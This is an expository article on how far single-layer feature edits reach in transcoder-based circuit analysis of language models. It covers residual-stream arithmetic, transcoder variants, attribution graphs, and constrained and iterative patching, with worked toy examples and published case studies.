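# How far single-layer edits reach in transcoder-based circuit analysis of language models

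## Transcoders, the residual stream and attribution graphs

Circuit analysis is a branch of interpretability research that tries to explain a language model's output by tracing which internal components produced it and how they affected one another. Much recent work relies on transcoders, networks that imitate a language model's MLPs using units, called features, that people can often interpret. A traced circuit is a hypothesis, which researchers test by removing or rescaling a feature's contribution, usually at one layer or a few, and observing how the output changes. How much can editing one feature at one layer change the output when every other layer still adds to the same running sum, the residual stream?

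### The running sum

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps one vector for each token position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of layer $l$ at one position as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

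The attention heads $h$ bring in information from other positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, the weights that set how much information it takes from each position, and then applies a linear map to that information. The MLP processes each position separately through a nonlinear function. Both add their output to the vector. Researchers call this accumulating vector the residual stream.

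After the last layer, the model divides the vector by a normalization factor $\sigma$ and takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's "unembedding" vector $u$. These dot products are the logits, which a softmax function turns into probabilities.

Since the stream is a sum, a logit is a sum too, as long as $\sigma$ stays fixed. Suppose a feature with activation $a$ adds the vector $a\,d$ to the stream. This vector contributes $a\,(d \cdot u)/\sigma$ to the logit, and deleting it while everything else stays fixed lowers the logit by exactly that amount. This is the feature's direct effect through the stream alone. No comparable formula limits the total effect, because every later head and MLP reads the changed stream and may write something different. The total effect can be larger or smaller than the direct effect, or have the opposite sign.

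### Three kinds of transcoder

The neurons of an MLP make poor units of analysis, since a single neuron tends to fire for many unrelated reasons. A transcoder is a much wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. In the per-layer version of Dunefsky and colleagues, with $x$ the input to the MLP,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

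Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion. Training minimizes

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\|_1$$

The squared term penalizes differences between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, and the other term penalizes activation, which keeps $z$ sparse. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from one such transcoder, mixed with features from a rival method, without knowing which method each came from. They judged 41 of the 50 interpretable.

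A skip transcoder adds a linear map that bypasses the features:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) proposed this design because a few active decoder vectors can span only a few dimensions, while an MLP's output may vary in many. Its training loss is squared error alone, and a TopK activation function enforces sparsity by keeping the K largest activations and setting the others to zero. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to the loss that pulls the number of active features towards a target. They also favour the bypass because MLPs seem to behave partly linearly, and a linear map can absorb that part so that the features represent the rest.

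The cross-layer transcoder is the version behind the best-known circuit studies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it for all layers at once:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and returns zero otherwise. A feature reads the stream at its own layer $\ell'$ but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of each later one. Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty summed over layers and features:

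$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. Because the tanh levels off, a very active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one. The loss has no term for how the original model divides computation among its layers, and some critics base arguments on this omission.

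The effect of a single-layer edit depends on the type of transcoder. A per-layer feature writes at only one layer, so its contribution there is everything it writes. A cross-layer feature at layer $\ell$ of an $L$-layer model has $L - \ell + 1$ decoder vectors, one for each layer from $\ell$ onward, and editing one of them doesn't change what the feature writes through the others.

### Three things called "skip"

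In its oldest sense, a skip connection, or residual connection, is part of the language model itself. It is the identity term in $x \mapsto x + f(x)$, which makes the residual stream a running sum. According to *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026), every frontier architecture uses skip connections or a variant, and some newer designs replace the identity with learnable mixing matrices. Because of the identity term, an edit at layer 5 is still present in the stream at layer 15 unless something in between cancels it.

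The transcoder's bypass, $W_{\text{skip}}$, runs from the input of an MLP to the output of the same MLP and has no features to inspect or edit. It can still carry an earlier feature's signal onward. If that feature adds $a\,d$ to the stream, the bypass at a later layer $m$ adds roughly $a\,W_{\text{skip}}^{m} d$ more, ignoring normalization. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, call the result an "effective" cross-layer transcoder. In their tests on GPT-2, the bypass lowered reconstruction error, but the graphs did not trace more of the computation back to the prompt. The bypass helped somewhat on a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

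Ameisen and colleagues also use "skip connections" to mean the decoders through which a cross-layer feature writes to later layers. For example, a decoder can connect a feature at layer 5 directly to the reconstructed MLP output at layer 9. The language model has no such link, because its layer 9 MLP responds only to the residual stream at layer 9. The decoder summarizes a regularity in that response. All three kinds of skip connection can occur together. The cross-layer transcoders of McDougall and colleagues, some of which have linear bypasses that each stay within one layer, replace parts of a model that has residual connections throughout.

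### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Attention runs as usual. Each layer's input now includes the earlier reconstructions, so errors compound, and the transcoder receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. With their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

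The replacement model is too loose a copy for explaining a particular output. For a single prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe in two steps. They add to each transcoder's output the exact amount by which it misses the MLP's output on that prompt:

$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$$

Then they freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on the prompt. The rewritten model now reproduces every logit of the original model, but only on that prompt.

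The terms $e^{\ell}$ become the graph's error nodes, which are constants that feed into later features but receive no input. Their share of the MLP output depends on the transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that its transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, which leaves 20 to 30% to the error terms. The share can be much larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues show a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, where almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes and the trace stops there. Error nodes also limit what the graph can predict about an edit, because they stay fixed in the local replacement model, while the part of the MLP's output they stand for may change in the real model when something upstream changes.

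The error terms guarantee an exact match on the unedited prompt, so that match is weak evidence that the two models will respond alike to edits. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the two models agree when perturbed.

### Why the effects become linear

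A transformer has three nonlinear operations: the MLP, the softmax that produces attention patterns, and the division by a normalization factor $\sigma$ that depends on the stream. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder removes the first from the path between features, because the transcoder's only nonlinearity is each feature's own activation function. Freezing the attention patterns and normalization factors removes the other two. When a head's pattern is a set of constants $\alpha$, its output is the weighted sum $\sum_s \alpha_s W_{OV}\,x_s$ over positions $s$, where $W_{OV}$ is the head's linear map. With $\sigma$ also constant, normalization is multiplication by a fixed number. The path from one feature's output to another's input then consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed matrices.

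Only the direct effects are linear. Each feature still has a threshold, so an edit that pushes an intermediate feature across it changes later features in a way that no single edge describes. Freezing attention also means the graph cannot explain how attention patterns form. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph correctly shows the earlier "Sally" contributing to the prediction "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, why the model looked back at that word, because it treats the attention pattern as fixed.

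### Attribution graphs and influence

An attribution graph lays out these linear effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the most likely output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the strength of the connection that the frozen model implies between the two. For per-layer features at the same position, connected through the residual stream alone, the virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. If that product is 0.3 and the source fires at 2, the source adds 0.6 to the target's input. For a cross-layer feature it sums over all the layers to which the source writes before the target reads:

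$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The matrix $J$ includes every linear path from layer $\ell$ to the target, through residual connections and frozen attention heads. A target's input before thresholding is the sum of its incoming edges. The edge $A_{s \to t}$ is therefore also the predicted drop in the target's input when $a_s$ is set to zero and nothing in between responds to the change.

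Most features reach the logits through other features, and influence measures all these routes together. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $M$, they compute

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The term $M^2$ covers two-step paths, $M^3$ covers three-step paths, and so on. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights. If a feature supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 40% of a logit's input, the first feature has an influence of 0.2 on the logit through this path. Because influence is computed from absolute values, a path that raises a logit and a path that lowers it add up instead of canceling. A feature with both kinds of path therefore scores high on influence, but deleting it may barely change the logit.

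The replacement score is the share of influence on the logits that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* reports about 0.8 for its smaller models, so about a fifth of the influence still starts at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

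A full graph can have millions of edges. Researchers prune it, by default keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then group features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, in a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the answer, so the three are grouped into one supernode. This grouping is a human judgement, and the features in a supernode may write to different layers, so editing "one node" of a published diagram often means editing several features at several layers.

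### Three senses of "local"

In "local replacement model", "local" means valid for one prompt. Claims about edits use the word differently. An edit may be called local because it touches only one layer, whatever happens afterwards, because its effect runs along one path, such as directly from a feature to a logit, or because it changes only one behaviour.

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. They found features for the planned word. Setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely when it was "an" but made almost no difference when it was "a". The effect was therefore fairly local, in the sense that it was mostly limited to one behaviour, although "a" is the models' default and may need less support.

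Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the edits with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects could reach the output. The effects were much weaker, and amplifying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the original effect had therefore passed through intermediate features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". The effect was also not limited to one layer, because they had picked features from any layer, based on what the features represent and how active they were on the prompt's last word.

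## How an edit is made and how it reaches the output

The result of an edit depends on the vector a researcher adds to the residual stream and on which later parts of the model can change in response. For example, the planning edits of Hanna and Ameisen lost most of their effect when no other feature could change in response. Published experiments differ in both respects, so two edits of the same feature on the same prompt can give quite different numbers.

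### The edit at one layer

An edit starts with an ordinary run of the model. The researcher records the input $x$ to one layer's MLP, computes the feature activations $z$, and picks new activations $z'$. For a per-layer transcoder, the decoder turns these into $W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}}$. As in the local replacement model, the researcher adds the error term $e = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, so that nothing changes when $z' = z$:

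$$y' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}} + e = \text{MLP}(x) + W_{\text{dec}}\,(z' - z)$$

The edited output is the real MLP output plus a correction that involves only the edited features. For one feature with activation $a$, decoder vector $d$ and steering factor $M$, the correction is

$$\delta = (M - 1)\,a\,d$$

Multiplying a feature's activation $a$ by 0 subtracts the feature's contribution once. A factor of −1 subtracts it twice, a factor of −4 subtracts it five times, and a factor of 5 adds four more copies. If the feature is off on the prompt, $a = 0$ and multiplying it has no effect, so the researcher has to set the activation to a specific value instead.

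Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, use the same formula on a version of Gemma 3 that processes images as well as text. They choose a target value $v$ for the feature and add $(v - z)\,d$ to the residual stream. However, they run their edits in a model whose MLPs are replaced with transcoders. Any response in later layers therefore comes from transcoders, and is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the transcoders respond as the original MLPs would. Ameisen and colleagues edit the original model, so its own MLPs respond in the layers after the edited ones.

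Much of the model's computation is unchanged when a researcher removes a feature. The layer's other features still write to the residual stream, including any that carry nearly the same information. The error term also remains, and with it whatever part of the signal the transcoder failed to reproduce. The linear bypass of a skip transcoder, the design from *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, stays the same because it depends only on the MLP's input $x$, which the edit doesn't change. Under a TopK function, no runner-up feature replaces the removed one, because the edit comes after the selection. The residual stream still contains everything that earlier layers wrote, and later layers have yet to add their output.

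These leftovers may explain why simple ablation often has so little effect. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, rather than to zero, before the model's predictions changed meaningfully. They suspect that their edits capture the underlying mechanism incompletely. In their acronym example, the group that promotes "D" as the first letter has six features, while the group that promotes "A" as the second letter has only one. Multiplying the "A" feature by −5 visibly affected the logit, but multiplying it by −1 barely did, partly because this feature acts on the logit through another group.

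A negative factor makes up for what the edit misses, but it also changes what the experiment measures. Feature activations cannot be negative, so no input could put the feature in that state. If the output changes at a factor of −5, that shows the model is sensitive to the direction $d$, but not what the model would have done without the feature.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose the edit adds $\delta$ at layer $\ell$, at the prompt's last token. By the end of the model, the stream at that position has changed by

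$$\Delta x = \delta + \sum_{m > \ell} \big(\Delta\text{attn}^{(m)} + \Delta\text{MLP}^{(m)}\big)$$

where the sum collects whatever later layers write differently because of the edit. Write $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ for the final normalization factor before and after. The logit of a token with unembedding vector $u$ then changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \frac{\delta \cdot u}{\sigma} + \sum_{m > \ell} \frac{\big(\Delta\text{attn}^{(m)} + \Delta\text{MLP}^{(m)}\big) \cdot u}{\sigma} + (x + \Delta x)\cdot u \left(\frac{1}{\sigma'} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

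The first term is the direct effect, and all three together are the total effect. The first is the only term that depends on just the feature and the edit.

Editing the stream can also change the normalization term. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, (3, 4), and $\sigma$ is its length, 5. If the logit is the first coordinate divided by $\sigma$, it equals 3/5 = 0.6. Removing a feature that contributed 2 to that coordinate leaves (1, 4). With $\sigma$ fixed at 5, the logit falls by 0.4, to 0.2. If the model recomputes $\sigma$, it shrinks to 4.12 and the logit falls by only 0.36, to 0.24. The drop is smaller because the remaining signal is divided by a smaller number, not because another component compensated for the edit.

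Normalization also weakens early edits. Ameisen and colleagues note that the length of the stream grows exponentially across layers in many models, as earlier researchers found in GPT-2 and two other model families. A write of size 1 is a tenth of a stream of length 10, but a hundredth of a stream of length 100. Later layers have to keep amplifying early information for it to matter at the end, so an early feature can have a tiny direct effect even where its total effect is large.

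The edit's token position also matters, because a feature at an earlier token can reach the final logit only if an attention head carries the change across. If every head's output stayed fixed, the direct effect of such an edit would be exactly zero. Attribution graphs therefore use "direct" slightly more broadly, to include changes that heads carry with their attention patterns fixed, as long as no MLP responds on the way. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper on a widely used open-source library for circuit tracing, uses the word in this sense. It defines an edge as the direct effect of one node on another, and a feature's weight as the total effect of setting that feature to zero.

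Researchers drew a similar distinction before transcoders existed. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on a different input and measures the change in the output, including the effects of all later changes in the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes path patching as isolating the effect of particular pathways. Both methods typically work with whole attention heads or MLPs, so the change they introduce mixes many signals. A feature edit instead adds a multiple of one known vector, which makes the cause of the change easier to identify if the feature's label is accurate.

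In many experiments, researchers report the change in a token's probability rather than in its logit, which adds another nonlinear step. When the model is already confident in a token, a large change in the logit can produce only a small change in probability. Lowering the logit by 1 reduces a probability of 0.5 to 0.27, but reduces a probability of 0.99 only to 0.97.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, measure probabilities in this way. They study models that decide what an AI agent should store and retrieve. They edit ten circuit features at a time, either setting them to zero or multiplying them by five. For comparison, they edit random active features from the same layers and token position, average the results over five draws, and report the difference between the circuit and random edits. This comparison is useful because subtracting almost any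 vector from the stream disturbs the output a little. But the control is imperfect because the random features aren't matched to the circuit features by the size of what they write, so a strong circuit feature may be compared with a weak random one.

### A toy example

A model with a single relevant direction can show how much the later response matters. Suppose a feature writes 2 along a logit's direction and all other early sources together write 1, so the stream contains $s = 3$. One later MLP reads $s$ and adds its output along the same direction. There is no normalization, and the logit is the final sum.

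In case A, the later MLP writes $-0.5s$, which is −1.5 on the unedited prompt, and the logit is 1.5. In case B, it writes $\max(0,\ 2.5 - s)$, which is 0 on the unedited prompt, and the logit is 3.

Removing the feature lowers $s$ to 1. If the researcher holds the later MLP at its original output, the logit falls by 2 in both cases, which is the direct effect. If the researcher lets the MLP recompute its output, it writes −0.5 in case A, 1 more than before, and the logit falls by only 1. In case B it writes 1.5, and the logit falls by only 0.5. The total effect is half the direct effect in case A and a quarter of it in case B, although the feature writes the same vector in both.

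With a steering factor $M$, the stream holds $s = 1 + 2M$, which gives the following changes in the logit.

| Steering factor | $s$ | Later MLP frozen | Case A, MLP free | Case B, MLP free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 1 (no edit) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

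Halving the feature lowers the logit by 0.5 in both cases, so that edit alone can't distinguish them. Full removal gives different results, but a single result still doesn't identify the mechanism. If a later MLP wrote $-0.75s$, removal would also lower the logit by 0.5, as in case B, even though the MLP would work on the same principle as in case A. The shape of the whole curve distinguishes the cases. It is a straight line in case A, while in case B the logit follows the feature one for one when $s$ is above 2.5 and stays constant below that.

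Weak ablation effects could come from a fixed counterweight (case A) or from a repair that begins only after the edit (case B), and researchers dispute how often each occurs. In case A, the later MLP already acts on the unedited prompt, so an attribution graph can show its effect, for example as an active feature that lowers the logit. In case B, a transcoder might represent the response as a feature that switches on when $s$ drops below 2.5. This feature is off on the unedited prompt, so the graph leaves it out. Someone using the graph to predict the edit's effect would expect a drop of 2 but observe a drop of 0.5, and nothing in the graph would explain the difference.

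### Double counting with cross-layer features

The single-layer formula covers only part of a cross-layer feature's effect. An edge from such a feature combines the feature's writes at several layers, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes, so an edit at one of those layers tests only part of the edge.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that running the model forward and subtracting a feature's decoder vector at every layer it writes to can count the feature's effect more than once. Suppose the decoders write 1 to the output of layer 2 and 0.5 to the output of layer 3, along the same direction. In the original model, layer 3 may write its 0.5 because it reads the 1 from layer 2. If so, subtracting 1 at layer 2 already makes layer 3 write 0.5 less. Subtracting the decoder's 0.5 at layer 3 as well brings the total change to −2.0, although the feature accounts for only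 1.5.

The excess grows with depth. If each later layer adds half of its input, an original signal of 1 grows to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 over three further layers. Subtracting the matching decoder vector at every layer, while the MLPs also respond to earlier subtractions, changes the residual stream by −6.75, twice the −3.375 needed to remove the signal.

Double counting doesn't always occur. If layer 3 responds to something earlier in the stream, such as the token itself, and ignores what layer 2 has written, then subtracting both decoder vectors gives the correct −1.5, and the single-layer edit produces too small a change. A cross-layer transcoder can have identical decoders in both cases, because it is trained to reconstruct accurately, not to capture the right order of causes.

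| Edit | Layer 3 responds to layer 2 | Layer 3 responds to the token |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract at layer 2 only, later MLPs free | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Subtract at layers 2 and 3, MLPs free | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Fix both outputs at precomputed values | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The last row is constrained patching.

### Constrained patching

To avoid double counting, Ameisen and colleagues compute the edited outputs before the edited run begins. The procedure goes as follows.

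1. Run the model normally and record every MLP output $y^{\ell}$, the feature activations $a_i$ and the attention patterns.
2. Choose the features to edit, their new activations $a_i'$ and a range of layers from $p$ to $q$.
3. For each layer in the range, compute the output that the MLP is to have:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + \sum_i (a_i' - a_i)\,W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell_i \to \ell}, \qquad p \le \ell \le q$$

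4. Run the model again with the outputs in the range fixed at these values and the attention patterns fixed at their recorded ones. After layer $q$, let the MLPs respond freely.

Step 4 sets each MLP output instead of adding to it, so the only changes to MLP outputs within the range are the ones the researcher chose. Layer 3 cannot subtract anything beyond those changes.

Constrained patching prevents layer outputs inside the edited range from responding to the changes the edit causes. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature at layer 1 edited over layers 1 to 5. The edit alters the stream that layer 3 reads, which changes the activations of features there. But the outputs of layers 4 and 5 are already fixed, so the effects of those changes on these layers are at least partly lost. The procedure also assumes that the transcoder's decoders correctly capture how much of each layer's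 output comes from the feature, so any error in the decoders carries over into the edit.

### Choosing the range of layers

Constrained patching requires choosing an end layer, and every choice has a drawback. If the range ends early, the edit leaves out the feature's writes to later layers, and the effect may be too small. If the range runs to the last layer, every MLP output from the edit onward is fixed, so the experiment measures a direct effect and not how the model responds. In the toy example, a range that ends before the later MLP gives a drop of 1 in case A and 0.5 in case B, while a range that includes it gives a drop of 2 in both. A reader who doesn't know the end layer can't tell whether a large effect means that later layers didn't alter the edit's effect or that the patch kept them from responding.

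An attribution graph can guide the choice of end layer. In the acronym example, the features for the word "Analytics" act on the logit mostly through features for saying parts of "DAG", which sit at layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and shrink after it as they moved the end layer later. Once the range includes the intermediate features, they can no longer pass the change along, because their layers' outputs are fixed. Varying the end layer is also informative, because the shape of the resulting curve depends on where the feature's signal gets picked up.

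In their main experiments on that prompt, though, Ameisen and colleagues used for each supernode the end layer that suppressed the logit the most. This is reasonable for testing whether a feature can affect the output at all, but it tends to overestimate how strongly the feature does so, because the maximum of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the typical one. In a broader test of how features affect one another, they fixed the range at the edited feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they call arbitrary. Fixing the range avoids this bias, but any effect that takes more than three layers to develop then depends on how the rest of the model propagates the change.

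Hanna and colleagues made such a choice when they edited Gemma 2's response to a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model normally answers with "Austin". They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and raised "California" features, found on a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. They constrained the edit to layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the edited features to have an effect, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer. In their published graph, the "Texas" group includes features from layers 4, 7 and 14. Anything these features write to the outputs of layers below 16 is outside the edited range, so it stays in the residual stream. The edit overrides this earlier "Texas" signal without removing it, which may be one reason the factors had to be so large.

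The end layer also determines which parts of the graph an experiment can test. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting C, and C raising the logit of a token. With attention patterns fixed, A's effect on B is linear and depends on the same vectors as the graph's edge between them. If the range ends at B's layer, the edit is guaranteed to reproduce that edge. Ameisen and colleagues note that suppressing A lowers B "for free". A drop in B therefore confirms almost nothing about the model. Changes in C and the token's logit are informative because they depend on MLPs whose outputs the researcher hasn't fixed.

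### Iterative patching

Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range after an edit. The researcher changes a feature at the first layer of the range and passes the altered stream to the next layer's encoder. This gives that layer's features new activations, and their decoders add a new contribution to the stream before it reaches the following layer. At the end of the range, the researcher puts the resulting stream back into the model, which runs the remaining layers. A change to one feature at layer 1 can alter two features at layer 2 and many more in later layers. Features that were off on the original prompt can switch on, including one like the repairing feature in case B of the toy example, if the transcoder has learned it. With a TopK transcoder, features also compete for selection, so a small change in the stream can replace one selected feature with another.

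This accounts for all of an edit's effects, but only as the transcoder represents them. Inside the range, each response is the transcoder's prediction of what the MLP would do, and the next layer takes that prediction as its input. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this repeated encoding and decoding can cause cascading errors. Suppose each real layer adds 0.5 times its input to the signal, while the transcoder predicts 0.6 times. Each step is off by less than 7%, but the predicted signal is about 21% too large after three layers and about 91% too large after ten. Real errors don't all point the same way, so they may partly cancel, but an error that pushes a feature across its threshold can change the result abruptly.

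Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking the edges of a graph because, with iterative patching, a mismatch between the graph and the result could come from a wrong edge or from accumulated errors, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which. Constrained patching keeps the edit exact but leaves out how layers within the range react to it. If the two methods give similar results over the same layers, those reactions probably matter little for that prompt. If the results differ, either the reactions matter or the transcoder predicts them badly.

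Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their original values in both procedures, so neither detects effects that work by changing where the model attends.

### Settings in open-source tools

The main public implementation is the circuit-tracer library. The version that Hanna and colleagues described in November 2025 uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching and "direct-effects" patching as options. A user who compares default results with the constrained experiments of Ameisen and colleagues is therefore comparing two different quantities.

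A user specifies an edit by giving a layer, a token position, a feature index and a new activation value. One example in the paper sets feature 3829 at layer 8, position 3 to 5. The new value replaces the original activation, so a setting of 5 amplifies a feature that fires at 2 and weakens one that fires at 8. To apply a steering factor instead, the user first records the original activations and multiplies them by the factor. The library returns the new logits and the new activations of all features, so the user can check whether intermediate features changed as the graph predicts.

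An edit can be made without a graph and kept in place while the model generates text. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan to continue and held its features for Spanish at −2 times their original values, at every position except the beginning-of-sequence token. The model continued in English. This kind of edit acts again at each new token, and every generated word becomes part of the input for the next. Its effect on a long passage can therefore be far larger than its effect on any one logit, and can't be cleanly split into direct and total effects.

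The settings also depend on the type of transcoder. The library's per-layer transcoders cover Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders are also available for Gemma 2 and a small Llama model, and with these the range of layers is another experimental setting. According to Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, the library added support for cross-layer transcoders in version 0.2.0.

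Lin's post also announced that users can make edits without programming in the web interface of Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features. They can steer single nodes or whole supernodes of a graph. They can also add a feature that the graph doesn't contain and choose its position and strength. Lin advises looking for such features in the later layers. An edit there is more likely to change the output visibly, because fewer layers remain that could dilute or oppose it. For the same reason, a successful edit there provides less evidence about how the rest of the model would have handled the signal.

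## The view that edits over a few layers confirm a traced circuit

Many researchers regard a successful edit over a few layers as good evidence for a traced circuit, even though the rest of the model keeps writing to the residual stream. They use an attribution graph, computed from a single unedited run, to predict which features and tokens should change when they suppress a given group of features, and which should stay much the same. If the edit produces that pattern in the original model, they argue, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because most changes to the stream would produce a different pattern or almost no effect.

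On this view, the unedited layers make the test harder to pass. They can fail to respond to the change, dilute it or counteract it, so an effect that still appears at the output is evidence about the whole model. A small effect is less informative. Ameisen and colleagues note that a mechanism can matter without being strictly necessary, since several mechanisms often contribute to the same output in parallel. They therefore mainly check whether the effects agree with the graph, not whether the model's answer collapses.

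### The greater-than circuit

An early example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model tends to continue with a two-digit number above 37. An earlier study examined this behaviour neuron by neuron and found that MLP 10, the second-to-last MLP, plays an important role. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same behaviour with transcoders, using all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17".

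The tracing method led to the same MLP. The features whose activations varied most across the prompts were strongly connected, through one attention head in layer 9, to two-digit numbers earlier in the text. The three most variable features each fired on years in a certain range and raised the logits of the years that follow.

To test how many features the behaviour needs, the researchers kept the $k$ most variable features in this layer and set the others to zero, then did the same with the layer's neurons. They scored each version by the probability it gave to valid later years minus the probability it gave to earlier ones. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, while reaching the same level needed many more neurons. The features did better than the neurons until the 24th feature was added back and performance dropped sharply. This feature raised the logits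 of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

The experiment supports the circuit because it removes almost everything in the layer except the features that the circuit relies on. However, it leaves all the other layers intact, so it shows only that a few features at layer 10 are enough when the rest of the model supplies its usual signals, not that the comparison of years takes place at that layer. This is also an easy case because only one later layer could respond to the edit.

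The 24th feature shows that even one remaining layer can matter. Adding the same amount to every year's logit doesn't change the odds between later and earlier years. So if the feature's direct effect was uniform across years, the drop in performance must have come through the final layer or through normalization.

### The acronym, basketball and addition edits

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues extended such tests from one layer to whole graphs. They used constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs in the edited range of layers in advance, and multiplied every feature in a supernode by −1. They then recorded the change in the logits and the total activation of every other supernode relative to its original value.

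The acronym prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right position, which in turn promote features for saying the whole acronym. When the researchers suppressed a word's features, the features for its letter weakened too. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" group, which combines their first letters.

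The same model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. The graph for this prompt has two parallel routes. In one, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general. In the other, features for Michael Jordan activate features related to basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

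Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the basketball logit, but a comparatively small effect on the other group. This is better evidence than a drop in the logit alone, because an edit that just disrupted the model would probably have weakened the other group too. Suppressing the "basketball discussion" features, which lie between Michael Jordan and the answer, also had a large effect on the logit.

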